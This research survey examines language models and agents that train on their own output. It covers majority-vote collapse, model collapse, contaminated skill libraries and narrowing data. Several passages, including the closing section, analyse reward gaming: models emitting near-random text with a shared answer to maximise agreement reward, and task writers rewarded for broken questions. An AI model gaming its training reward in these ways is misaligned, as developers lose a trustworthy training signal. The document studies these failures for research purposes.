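A model that trains only on its own output cannot gain information that it does not already have, so it may seem odd that such training ever helps. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain it as "sharpening". A model may rarely generate a good answer but still give it a high score when it sees one. Training can then make that answer more common. The sharpened model approximates

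$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_y \, r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x),$$

where $r_{\text{self}}$ is the score that the original model gives to answer $y$ for question $x$. In the simplest case, the score is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The developer samples several answers to each question, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes on it. Aksitov's search agent did something similar when it kept the candidate with the lowest perplexity at each step.

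This works only if the model's scores are higher for better answers. Huang and colleagues found this pattern when Phi-3.5-Mini attempted a set of maths problems: its correct answers had noticeably higher probabilities than its wrong ones, so the right habit had the higher keep rate in the odds formula. On a subject where the model is confidently wrong, the same procedure would favour the wrong habit.

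Fine-tuning also needs good answers to appear among the samples, so the original model must assign them enough probability. Huang's team proved that reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement by deliberately exploring unlikely answers. For a search agent, retrieved documents also add outside information, provided the filter uses it.

### Rewarding agreement

In majority-vote training, as with R-Zero's solver, a model is rewarded for every attempt that matches its own most common answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a threshold for questions with only two possible answers. With enough samples, the majority is wrong whenever the chance of a correct answer is below one half. When more answers are possible, a wrong answer can be the most common with less than half of the attempts. If 30% of attempts agree on one wrong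 answer, 25% are right and the rest are scattered among other answers, the model is rewarded for the wrong answer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this reward does to the majority answer's share $p$. If training fully optimised the reward from one vote, the new share $p'$ would satisfy

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{1/\beta},$$

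where $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. This is the odds formula with $e^{1/\beta}$ as the factor. A real update covers only part of that distance, but if the majority answer stays the same, repeated updates push its share towards 100% whether or not it is correct.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested majority-vote training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 attempts at each training problem. They measured accuracy on three separate sets of competition problems. At its best, the method roughly doubled the model's original accuracy. With two of the three training sets, it matched the peak the same model reached when trained on correct answers.

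On the third training set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on correct answers kept producing gains. When accuracy collapsed, the model's reward for agreement among its own answers rose sharply. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the maximum reward because all 32 of its answers to a question agree.

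The reasoning a model writes before a repeated wrong answer can remain coherent. *Co-rewarding*, another 2025 study of collapse, found that models trained by majority vote on maths scored about the same on other tests before and after the collapse. This suggests that the models kept most of their reasoning and only added the same wrong answer at the end.

Later experiments suggest the collapse is general. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting and with four rewards based on the model's confidence. Accuracy eventually fell under nearly every setting, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that majority voting failed in prolonged training for every model except one specialised in maths, and that a confidence reward was not stable for any model. For programming, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards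 Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) also reports that confidence rewards helped early in training but later risked reinforcing wrong solutions.

#### Losses that the average hides

Average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at many individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked three models' performance on each problem as they trained on the test questions, using majority votes in place of the correct answers. Overall, 21.6% of problems got worse, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

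The damage depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Llama's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because gains on other problems outweighed these losses. Once most votes went to a wrong answer, the correct answer rarely recovered. On the problems Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of votes early in training and almost none by the final third.

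#### Scattered and shared errors

A wrong vote on one question does not necessarily reinforce the wrong answer, because a model trains on many questions at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other questions in the batch accounted for the rest. If the errors on those other questions push the model in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out.

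Wilson and colleagues reversed about 20% of a set of correct labels in two ways. When they chose the labels at random, the average training update still pointed in the right direction. When they reversed the labels of the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, the update's agreement with the correct direction fell from 1 to 0.29. Majority-vote errors behaved like the random ones. During a short training run, the model's majority answer became correct on 13 of 66 difficult test problems where it had been wrong.

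So the odds formula fits isolated wrong answers less well than habits shared by many tasks, such as accepting the first search result or never admitting failure. The cancellation is also imperfect. On MATH-500, a vote among 64 samples was right for 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after majority-vote training and 84.5% after training on correct answers. The runs lasted only about 20 steps, and errors were already accumulating slightly faster than chance would predict.

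### Repeated rounds with no filter

If every attempt enters the data, the two keep rates are equal, so the formula predicts no change. In practice, models tend to get slightly worse. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) had two OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, generate a billion tokens of ordinary text and train on it. They repeated this for three rounds. In some runs, the models wrote each text from scratch, and in others they continued 3 or 64 tokens of real text.

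The smaller model's average score on six standard tests fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the starting text. The larger model's average fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. When GPT-4o compared samples of the synthetic text with real training text, it picked the real text as better more often in each later round.

Nakamura and colleagues also tried a perplexity filter for one round with the smaller model. The best version scored 59.9, the same as the original model. Training on a billion tokens of real text gave better results than training on synthetic text at both model sizes, so the training settings alone do not explain the decline.

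They conclude that when self-improvement succeeds, the gains probably come from pipelines in which people design the prompts, tasks and filters. This is plausible and fits the amount of human design in the agents described so far. But they didn't test such a pipeline, and they studied free text with no tool results or task rewards. Their experiment shows that repetition alone does not help, but it doesn't rule out self-improvement by a well-designed agent.

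### Collapse with a real grader

A model can get worse with further training even when the check on its output is reliable. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on competitive programming with a grader that ran each program and rewarded only working code. The share of problems the model solved on a single attempt rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

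That was a single run, but shorter runs with several random seeds and two model sizes showed the same rise and fall. Under the odds formula, wrong programs should disappear because they earn no reward, so the collapse must come from a part of training that the formula leaves out. Lin suggests that continued training narrows the model around brittle patterns that earned rewards earlier and overwrites its broader coding ability. A penalty for moving too far from a reference model did not prevent the collapse.

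Lin mostly used REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning, but GRPO gave a better final result. After ten consecutive runs of 20 steps, the model solved 20.7% of problems with GRPO and 11.8% with REINFORCE. With both methods, scores still ended each run about 17 points below that run's peak. Some of that gap may be noise, because the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates the model's performance. Collapse is not inevitable with a reliable reward, since Shafayat's model kept improving when it trained on correct answers.

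### Mistakes stored outside the model

Some agents learn without changing their parameters. After a task, the agent writes a short piece of advice, called a skill, which goes into the prompt for later tasks. Mistakes can still build up, because the agent reads its old skills when it writes new ones. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, studied this on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, in which an agent works at the command line and a program checks the result.

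| Round | Tasks solved, all skills admitted | Skills | Tasks solved, skills checked first | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

With no checks, success peaked at 105 skills and then fell. Shang and colleagues call this a tipping point, beyond which contamination outweighs the benefit of new skills, and describe the damage as irreversible. Deleting the eight skills they identified as harmful raised success only from 50% to 52%. One faulty skill, about resolving conflicts in the version-control system Git, had already shaped two later skills, which remained after it was deleted.

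"Irreversible" is too strong a word, because it describes only the effect of deleting bad skills afterwards. A developer who had saved the 105 skills from round three could restore them. Even deleting the harmful skills and everything written under their influence left success about six points below the peak, so inherited mistakes may not explain the whole drop. Some of it could come from an overcrowded prompt or from chance, since the fall from 62% to 50% amounts to six tasks out of 50.

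#### When a search agent finds its own writing

Another version of the problem arises when people publish a search agent's answers online and the agent later retrieves them as sources. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this without training any model. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents.) Each simulation began with real web pages about a question, such as who the best streamers on Twitch are. A model wrote ten answers based on these pages, then expanded one or more of them into articles. These articles joined or replaced the original sources, and the model answered the question again.

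Druck and Smith ran 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 79.6% ended in collapse. A simulation counted as collapsed if all ten answers to a list question named the same items or, for other questions, if every pair of answers they compared were paraphrases. After five rounds of the Twitch example, each streamer appeared in either all of the answers or none of them. Repeating the simulation left different streamers on the list, so which ones remained depended partly on chance.

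In the most realistic design, new self-written articles competed with the original pages in a search. In the largest test of this design, which used 742 list questions, the share of questions with identical lists rose from 7% to 74%. Answers did not collapse in a control experiment without self-written articles.

Models cite their own articles far more often than other sources. In the second round of one experiment, models cited 38.9% of the self-written articles they received, 9.4% of other AI-written pages and 7.4% of human-written ones. The self-written articles answered the question more directly, but this explains only part of the difference. Among sources with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, models still cited their own 38.2% of the time and the original pages 13.3%.

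These figures measure how similar the answers became, not how accurate they were. Druck and Smith left out questions with a single correct answer, did not simulate other people publishing new pages, and have not yet tested agents that choose their own searches. Still, the result shows a weakness in using search results as an independent check. If an agent retrieves its own earlier mistake, a judge will find that the document supports the agent's answer, and the trace can enter the training data.

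### What stops the growth

#### Checks independent of the model

In the earlier example, the filter kept 90% of wrong attempts and 60% of right ones. Suppose the developer adds a second check that passes half of the wrong attempts and 95% of the right ones, with errors independent of the first filter's. The wrong habit then shrinks from 10% to about 3.3% after five rounds, instead of growing to 46%. The second check can make many errors, as long as they aren't the same ones the first filter makes. A second check that made the same errors would pass nearly every wrong attempt that reached it and leave the growth unchanged.

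Shang's skill experiment suggests that testing what a skill does is more useful than having a language model review it. Before admitting a skill, the program checked its format, tested the agent with and without it on 14 separate tasks, and had a language model review it. A final step kept only the combination of skills that worked best together. With the full procedure, the agent solved 72% of tasks. This fell to 62% without the practical test, but only to 68% without the model's review. These differences are uncertain because the evaluation used 50 tasks.

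Answers from an earlier version of the model are an easier substitute to obtain, and they don't change as the model trains. When Shafayat and colleagues used the original model's majority answers as fixed labels, training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. With another model, Wilson's team found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but pushed the model much less strongly in the correct direction. Fixed labels may therefore make training more stable but reduce how much the model learns, and they preserve the original model's mistakes.

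#### Early stopping

In Shafayat's experiment, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. Correct answers for 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, were enough to find a good stopping point. Stopping early this way therefore requires a small amount of human annotation. Choosing Dr. Zero's second round over its weaker third also amounts to early stopping, but that choice relied on the final test scores.

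Training on easier problems can delay the need to stop. Shafayat's team selected the third of the DAPO problems on which the model's answers agreed most, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. The model then trained for three passes through this subset without collapsing.

The flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, is another warning sign that can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Lin and colleagues found that it rises while answers are still competing and falls before accuracy does. They used it to reduce or skip risky updates, which raised average accuracy from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B.

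For code, Lin's study tested a rule that started each run from the previous run's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and stopped it at most three steps past the step at which the previous run had peaked. With REINFORCE, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's final score from 11.8% to 22.2%. With GRPO, the average fell from 20.7% to 17.0% because one of the three chains of runs collapsed in its last run. Stopping rules help on average in some settings, but they can't prevent a run from failing within a few steps.

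#### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Lin also restarted training from different points in the run that had collapsed. After 20 more steps, the model from step 50 solved 81% of problems and the model from step 150 solved none, but their averages over those 20 steps were much closer, at 27% and 24%. A good checkpoint preserves the progress made so far, but the same training method can ruin it again. In another comparison on Python tasks, always continuing from the best checkpoint ended at 0.4%, while ordinary training ended at 24.2%.

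Returning to an earlier version of the agent also means restoring everything it learns from. Restoring old parameters does not remove faulty skills from the prompt or wrong traces from a dataset that carries over between rounds, so the developer needs earlier copies of the prompt and dataset too. For search agents, this includes the document collection. A fixed collection, like the Wikipedia passages that Dr. Zero searches, keeps the agent's own articles out of its training, but it slowly goes out of date. On the live web, the developer cannot withdraw pages that other people have already published.

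## Why does self-generated data become narrow?

A dataset can become narrow even if every trace in it is correct. An agent that practises mostly on driving directions and order totals will get better at those while other skills drop out of the data, and even a perfect correctness filter won't detect the loss. Three processes cause this. Task writers return to tasks that are easy to write, filters keep the tasks that the model can already solve, and repeated sampling loses rare cases by chance. A remedy for one may not fix the others.

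### Task writers repeat themselves

A language model asked for a new task tends to write a probable one. The WebArena study, *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks*, took several precautions against this. The prompt showed the model four example tasks, two from the benchmark and two that it had invented earlier, and asked for something dissimilar on a different website. A program then rejected any task with a cosine similarity of 0.70 or more to an earlier invention. (Cosine similarity compares the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent two texts, and a value of 1 means the closest possible match.)

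The researchers published four of the accepted tasks as a sample. Three involve subscriptions: buying one to The Economist, finding coupons for a one-year Adobe subscription, and subscribing to Grammarly's premium plan. The fourth is to look up the nutrition facts for a salad. Four tasks are too few to estimate a rate of repetition, but they show how easily a recurring theme can pass the threshold.

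Task writers also prefer simple structures. Even with a search tool, R-Zero wrote almost only one-hop questions.

### Filters keep what the model can already solve

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at an easy type of task, which it solves 60% of the time, and 1,000 at a hard type, which it solves 5% of the time. A perfect filter keeps 600 easy traces and 50 hard ones. The attempts were evenly split, but the kept data is 92% easy and 8% hard. In general, if type $i$ makes up a share $a_i$ of the attempts and the agent solves it with probability $p_i$, its share of the kept data is

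$$s_i = \frac{a_i\, p_i}{\sum_j a_j\, p_j}.$$

If people fix the list of tasks, each round starts from an even split, and the imbalance shrinks if the agent improves at the hard type. If a proposer instead writes the next tasks by imitating the kept ones, the odds in favour of the easy type grow twelvefold each round, as long as the success rates stay the same.

| Round | Easy type's share of kept data | Hard type's share of kept data |
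|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 99.94% | 0.06% |

An imperfect filter can hide the problem. The WebArena filter kept 43% of successes and 4.4% of failures. At those rates, about 276 easy traces and 63 hard ones would remain, so the hard type would make up 19% of the data. That looks more balanced than 8%, but two thirds of the hard traces would be failures.

Keeping at most one trace per task helps more. With 100 tasks of each type and ten attempts at each, the agent solves nearly every easy task at least once and about 40 of the hard ones, which raises the hard type's share to 29%. This assumes that the agent has the same 5% chance of solving every hard task on each attempt. If it always solves five of the hard tasks and never solves the other 95, extra attempts add no new hard tasks to the data.

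### Repeated sampling loses rare cases

Model collapse became widely known through a 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In it, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied a loop with no filter, in which each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output.

The simplest version of their argument assumes that every model reproduces its training data perfectly. If a case has probability $q$ and the model generates $M$ samples, the chance that the case never appears is

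$$(1-q)^M .$$

A case with probability $q = 1/M$ should appear once on average in $M$ samples, but it has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return. Given enough generations, only one case remains, and each case's chance of being that one equals its original share of the data. Something that makes up 1% of the original data therefore has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing. Shumailov's team call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

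Real models also introduce errors because a network may be unable to represent the data exactly and training may not find the best fit. *ForTIFAI* (2025) illustrates this by repeatedly fitting a bell curve to samples from the previous fit. The curve drifts away from the original even when the fitting method is accurate, and faster when it is noisy.

For the language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 tokens to follow each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, and they trained the next generation of the model on it. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

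Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. Training on generated text with no original data worsened performance, a loss the paper gives as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The phrase is ambiguous, but it probably means perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, since the model trained on real text scored 34. When every generation's training set included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

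Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some strange text that the first model would almost never have produced. Shumailov's team generated the text with beam search, which probably contributed to the narrowing. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it favours common phrasing even before chance has any effect.

#### Keeping the old data

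Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues published the main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), the same year. They pointed out that most of these experiments throw away the old data at each step, whereas new text on the internet is added to the old. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the originals and those from all earlier generations.

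Because accumulation also adds training data, a third test grew the dataset just as fast but used only the latest model's stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original data helps beyond making the dataset larger. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories. The experiment therefore supports keeping a fixed source from outside the loop, whether or not humans wrote it.

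A simple linear model explains the difference. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, generation $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much, and the total stays bounded:

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64 .$$

In the third arrangement, generation $i$ adds $1/i$ as much, and that sum grows slowly but without limit.

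Rare content can disappear even when the average error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. When data accumulated, the models kept major features such as apparent gender but seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs cases where those assumptions don't hold and collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

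#### How much human data is enough?

In 2026 several news reports suggested that models trained on their own output need almost no outside data to avoid collapse. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported that a single human-made data point could prevent collapse, and King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* also described a single point from outside the training loop as enough. Both reports were based on *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), which appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026.

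The result is real but much narrower than the headlines. It concerns exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve, and the single data point is a new one in every round of training. "Preventing collapse" also means less than it seems to. One of the paper's examples is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as phone calls per hour and has one parameter, its average. Without outside data, the fitted average eventually reaches zero and stays there. With $m$ outside counts per round and a true average of $\vartheta_0$, the paper's formula implies that the fitted average keeps wandering around the truth with a standard deviation of

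$$\sqrt{\frac{\vartheta_0}{2m}} .$$

If the true average is 2, adding one outside count per round leaves the model's estimate with a standard deviation of 1, however much synthetic data is used alongside it. The estimate doesn't get stuck at zero, but it may be badly wrong in any given round. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks operate in a very different regime.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, September 2026) reaches a much less reassuring conclusion about what ratio of human to synthetic data keeps a model close to a stable balance between the two. Earlier work measured closeness with straight-line distance, which is misleading when there are many possible outputs. For example, if two models each spread their probability evenly over a different half of a million possible outputs, the straight-line distance between them is only 0.002.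 The paper's measure puts them at the maximum distance.

Under the stricter measure, the ratio they suggest for keeping error small grows slightly faster than $n^{5/2}$, where $n$ is the number of possible outputs. Under the old measure, it grows in proportion to $n$. Doubling the number of outputs would therefore multiply the ratio by at least 5.7 instead of 2. They prove that enough human data guarantees stability, but a real model might remain stable with less. The two papers are compatible because avoiding total collapse is much easier than staying accurate across every possible output.

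Changing the training loss may also delay collapse. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reports on a method that gives less weight to words the model already predicts with great confidence. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times the proportion of synthetic data before showing signs of collapse.

### Why a filtered loop is different

In the unfiltered loop, a case's expected share in the next round equals its current share, so it disappears only through random sampling, and larger samples slow the loss. A filter shifts the shares in the same direction every round, and larger samples do not remove that shift. In the earlier example, the kept data is 92% easy whether the agent makes two thousand attempts or two million. Accumulating data across rounds does not correct the imbalance either, because ten rounds that are each 92% easy form a pool that is 92%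 easy. Accumulation does preserve hard traces that a later round would have lost, and it helps more if the pool includes hard examples from another source.

Agents have some protection that the unfiltered loop lacks. A search engine returns text that the model didn't write, and a fixed task list keeps including tasks that require rare skills. Many systems also start each round of fine-tuning from the original model, so the model can retain a skill that is missing from one round's data. The filter can also remove errors that would otherwise build up.

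Self-generated data can also narrow faster when the dataset is small. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) calculates that in Shumailov's simplest model, the time to total collapse grows in proportion to the amount of data. With a web-sized dataset, developers could train trillions of models before they saw collapse begin. Agent datasets are much smaller. The WebArena filter kept 58 traces in its first round, and a skill that appears in 1% of traces has a 56% chance of being absent from a random sample of 58.

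### Skills gained and lost on WebArena

Because an overall success rate doesn't show which skills an agent has gained or lost, Patel and colleagues devised a capability score. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, such as one for finding the driving time between two places. The researchers combined similar templates, which left 136 groups, and gave an agent one point for each group in which it completed at least one task. Tasks that an agent could pass by always answering "N/A" did not count.

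The score rose from 15.44% to 19.12% for both agents trained on kept traces, one with invented examples and one without. The table converts the scores into groups.

| Training data | Groups with a success, of 136 | Groups gained | Groups lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompts only | 21 | – | – |
| Kept traces | 26 | 9 | 4 |
| Kept traces and invented examples | 26 | 10 | 5 |
| Invented examples only | 23 | 14 | 12 |
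| Kept traces, second round | 23 | – | – |

Every self-trained version of the agent covered more groups than the original, so self-training did not simply narrow it. But the agent lost several groups even as it gained five overall, and a second round cut that gain to two. The agent trained only on invented examples changed most. It retained 9 of the original 21 groups, and its traces were about 1.6 times as long as those of the agent trained on kept traces, with many more invalid actions. It was also the only agent that learned to copy a code repository on GitLab, so invented examples can add something that an agent's own successes don't contain.

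All three agents from the first round lost the ability to subscribe to a shop's newsletter, including the two whose invented examples had included subscriptions. Small differences here deserve caution, because a single lucky success earns a point. If the original agent subscribed by luck, it never reliably had the ability that its successors seemed to lose.

### Does reinforcement learning shrink the range of solvable problems?

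An agent that succeeds more often on its first try may still be able to solve fewer problems overall. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If $c$ of $n$ recorded attempts at a problem were correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For self-generated data, success over many attempts matters because a filter can only keep a correct trace if the model produces one.

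Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the Yue team behind Dr. Zero), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

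The original model's wider range does not seem to come from lucky guesses. The researchers read its reasoning for 25 very hard questions that it had sometimes answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Making the trained model's output more random recovered only part of the lost range. These results fit the view of self-training as sharpening, and selection may explain how it happens. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and gets eight attempts, all eight fail about two thirds of the time, and the problem then gives GRPO no training signal. Distillation instead widened the range, since a stronger teacher supplies solutions that the student would not have found.

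Tool use may be different, because an agent can combine retrieved facts in ways that a model working alone cannot. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a search tool. They trained one agent by reinforcement learning on 200 questions and another to imitate expert traces for the same questions. The table covers 100 test questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first.

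| Measure | Original | Reinforcement learning | Imitation of expert traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved within 64 attempts | 77 | 81 | 73 |
| Different search sequences per question | 40.1 | 45.5 | 14.7 |

The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved five questions that the original never did, and failed on one that the original had solved. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The trained agent's success rate on a single attempt fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%. The evidence for a difference between the two training methods is stronger. Only the reinforcement-learning agent solved nine of the questions, and only the imitation-trained agent solved one other. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

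This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a search agent, but weak evidence that it broadens one. The loss of variety under imitation should concern anyone who fine-tunes on a small set of similar traces. But Zhai and colleagues built the expert traces from the dataset's annotations, so the result may not apply to traces that an agent wrote itself. They also tested only one small model, which searched only ten paragraphs per question.

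### Keeping the data broad

#### Different wording and different skills

Similarity thresholds take little compute and remove near-copies. Self-Instruct compared shared words and the WebArena study compared meaning, but neither comparison captures what an agent must do to complete a task. "How long is the drive from Leeds to York?" and "I'm leaving Leeds by car; when will I reach York if I set off at noon?" look fairly different, yet both require the agent to look up one route. "Show order 178" and "Cancel order 178" differ by one word, but they require different actions with very different consequences. A strict threshold could keep both driving questions and reject one of the order requests as a near-copy. A question can also mention several facts and still need only one search.

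The capability score has the same weakness, because Patel and colleagues formed its groups by text similarity. The template about driving time between two cities appears in two of the 136 groups, so one skill can add two points to the score. Comparing tasks by the tools they require, the order of the calls and the state those calls change would come closer to measuring skill, though it takes more work.

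#### Quotas by task type

A quota directly counteracts the filter's bias toward easy tasks, but it requires either discarding easy traces or making more attempts at hard tasks. In the earlier example, an even split would use all 50 hard traces and only 50 of the 600 easy ones. Keeping all 600 easy traces and matching them with 600 hard ones would take 12,000 hard attempts.

A quota also lets in more errors when the filter is imperfect. At the WebArena filter's rates, 94% of the kept easy traces are correct, compared with 34% of the hard ones. Giving both types equal weight lowers overall precision from 82% to 64%. A developer who wants a quota for hard tasks therefore needs a more accurate filter for those tasks.

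Existing quotas often balance something other than skill. The WebArena study balanced the first, middle and last steps of traces, which ensures practice at starting and stopping but doesn't control the kind of task. Dr. Zero's fixed mix of one- to four-hop questions comes closer to balancing skills, although two questions with the same number of hops can still exercise the same skill.

#### Aiming new tasks at weak spots

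Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvolve*, presented at the ACL conference in July, let the agent's own failures decide which tasks to write next. While the agent trains with GRPO, a program looks for three signals:

- Forgetting: the agent fails a task that it completed recently.
- Uncertainty: some attempts at a task succeed and others fail.
- Rarity: the agent uses a pattern of actions that accounts for only a small share of all those seen so far, such as under 5%.

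A language model reads each flagged trace, summarises what went wrong and explores the environment again from there. It turns what it finds into a new task with a solution. The task is used for training if an agent executes the solution successfully, or if a failed execution still earns some reward.

The paper's headline gains over untrained models are 15.6 to 19.4 points, averaged over tests on AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). A fairer comparison is with models trained using GRPO on a fixed set of generated tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on AppWorld's normal test and BFCL's multi-turn test.

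| Model | AppWorld, untrained | AppWorld, fixed tasks | AppWorld, CoEvolve | BFCL, untrained | BFCL, fixed tasks | BFCL, CoEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2 | 26.8 | 28.0 | 13.5 | 56.0 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 28.6 | 35.7 | 26.5 | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 | 48.8 | 54.8 | 43.5 | 64.0 | 67.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary training, and the targeted tasks add between 1 and 7 points. With untargeted exploration, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.4 on AppWorld and 60.5 on BFCL, so the signals add about 5 and 2.5 points. These figures slightly overstate the gain, because its two scores with the signals come from different settings for how often to generate tasks, each the better one for that benchmark. The setting that gave 35.7 on AppWorld gave 58.0 on BFCL, no better than training on fixed tasks.

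The forgetting signal contributed most. Removing it lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average over the two tests from 49.4 to 45.2, while removing either of the other signals lowered it by about 2 points. Even so, the CoEvolve agent failed a third of the AppWorld tasks that the agent trained on fixed tasks completed. It still completed more tasks overall, and some of those failures may reflect ordinary variation between runs.

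Yang and colleagues also cite the moderate text similarity between generated and test tasks as evidence of diversity, but that again measures wording. Their transfer test is more informative about skill. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on AppWorld tasks alone raised its BFCL score from 26.5 to 45.0. Training it on BFCL tasks raised its AppWorld score much less, from 16.7 to 19.0.

All three signals depend on what the agent has already done. The agent must have completed a task before it can forget how to do it, succeeded at a task at least once for that task to count as uncertain, and used a pattern of actions for that pattern to count as rare. A skill the agent has never shown triggers none of these signals, so tasks that exercise it have to come from untargeted exploration or from outside the loop.

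## How do the task writer and the solver learn to game the reward?

A task writer drifts towards easy, repetitive tasks even when nobody trains it. Training it on a reward also teaches it to write whatever scores well. Many of the rewards described so far depend on the solver's pass rate, which can be low because a question is good or because it is broken.

### What the pass rate rewards

With five attempts per question, Dr. Zero's difficulty reward is 1 if exactly one attempt matches the reference answer and 0.25 if four do. If the proposer writes a question with a wrong reference answer and exactly one of the solver's attempts happens to make the same mistake, that question earns a higher reward than a sound question that the solver answers correctly four times out of five.

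The same bias appears on average. If each attempt matches the reference answer with probability $p$, the expected reward over $n$ attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{n}{n-1}\Big[(1-p) - (1-p)^n\Big],$$

where the last term removes the cases in which no attempt matches. With five attempts, the reward is highest when $p$ is about one third. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the reference answer is right or how many documents the question requires. The table applies it to four imaginary questions.

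| Question | Chance that an attempt matches | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer, a mistake the solver makes one time in five | 20% | 0.59 |
| Obscure fact stated in a single passage | 40% | 0.65 |
| Sound question that the solver usually gets right | 80% | 0.25 |
| Genuine four-hop question, almost too hard for the solver | 3% | 0.14 |

The wrong reference answer also harms the solver. When the solver trains on that question, only the attempt that repeated the mistake gets a positive advantage, and any correct answers among the other four count as failures.

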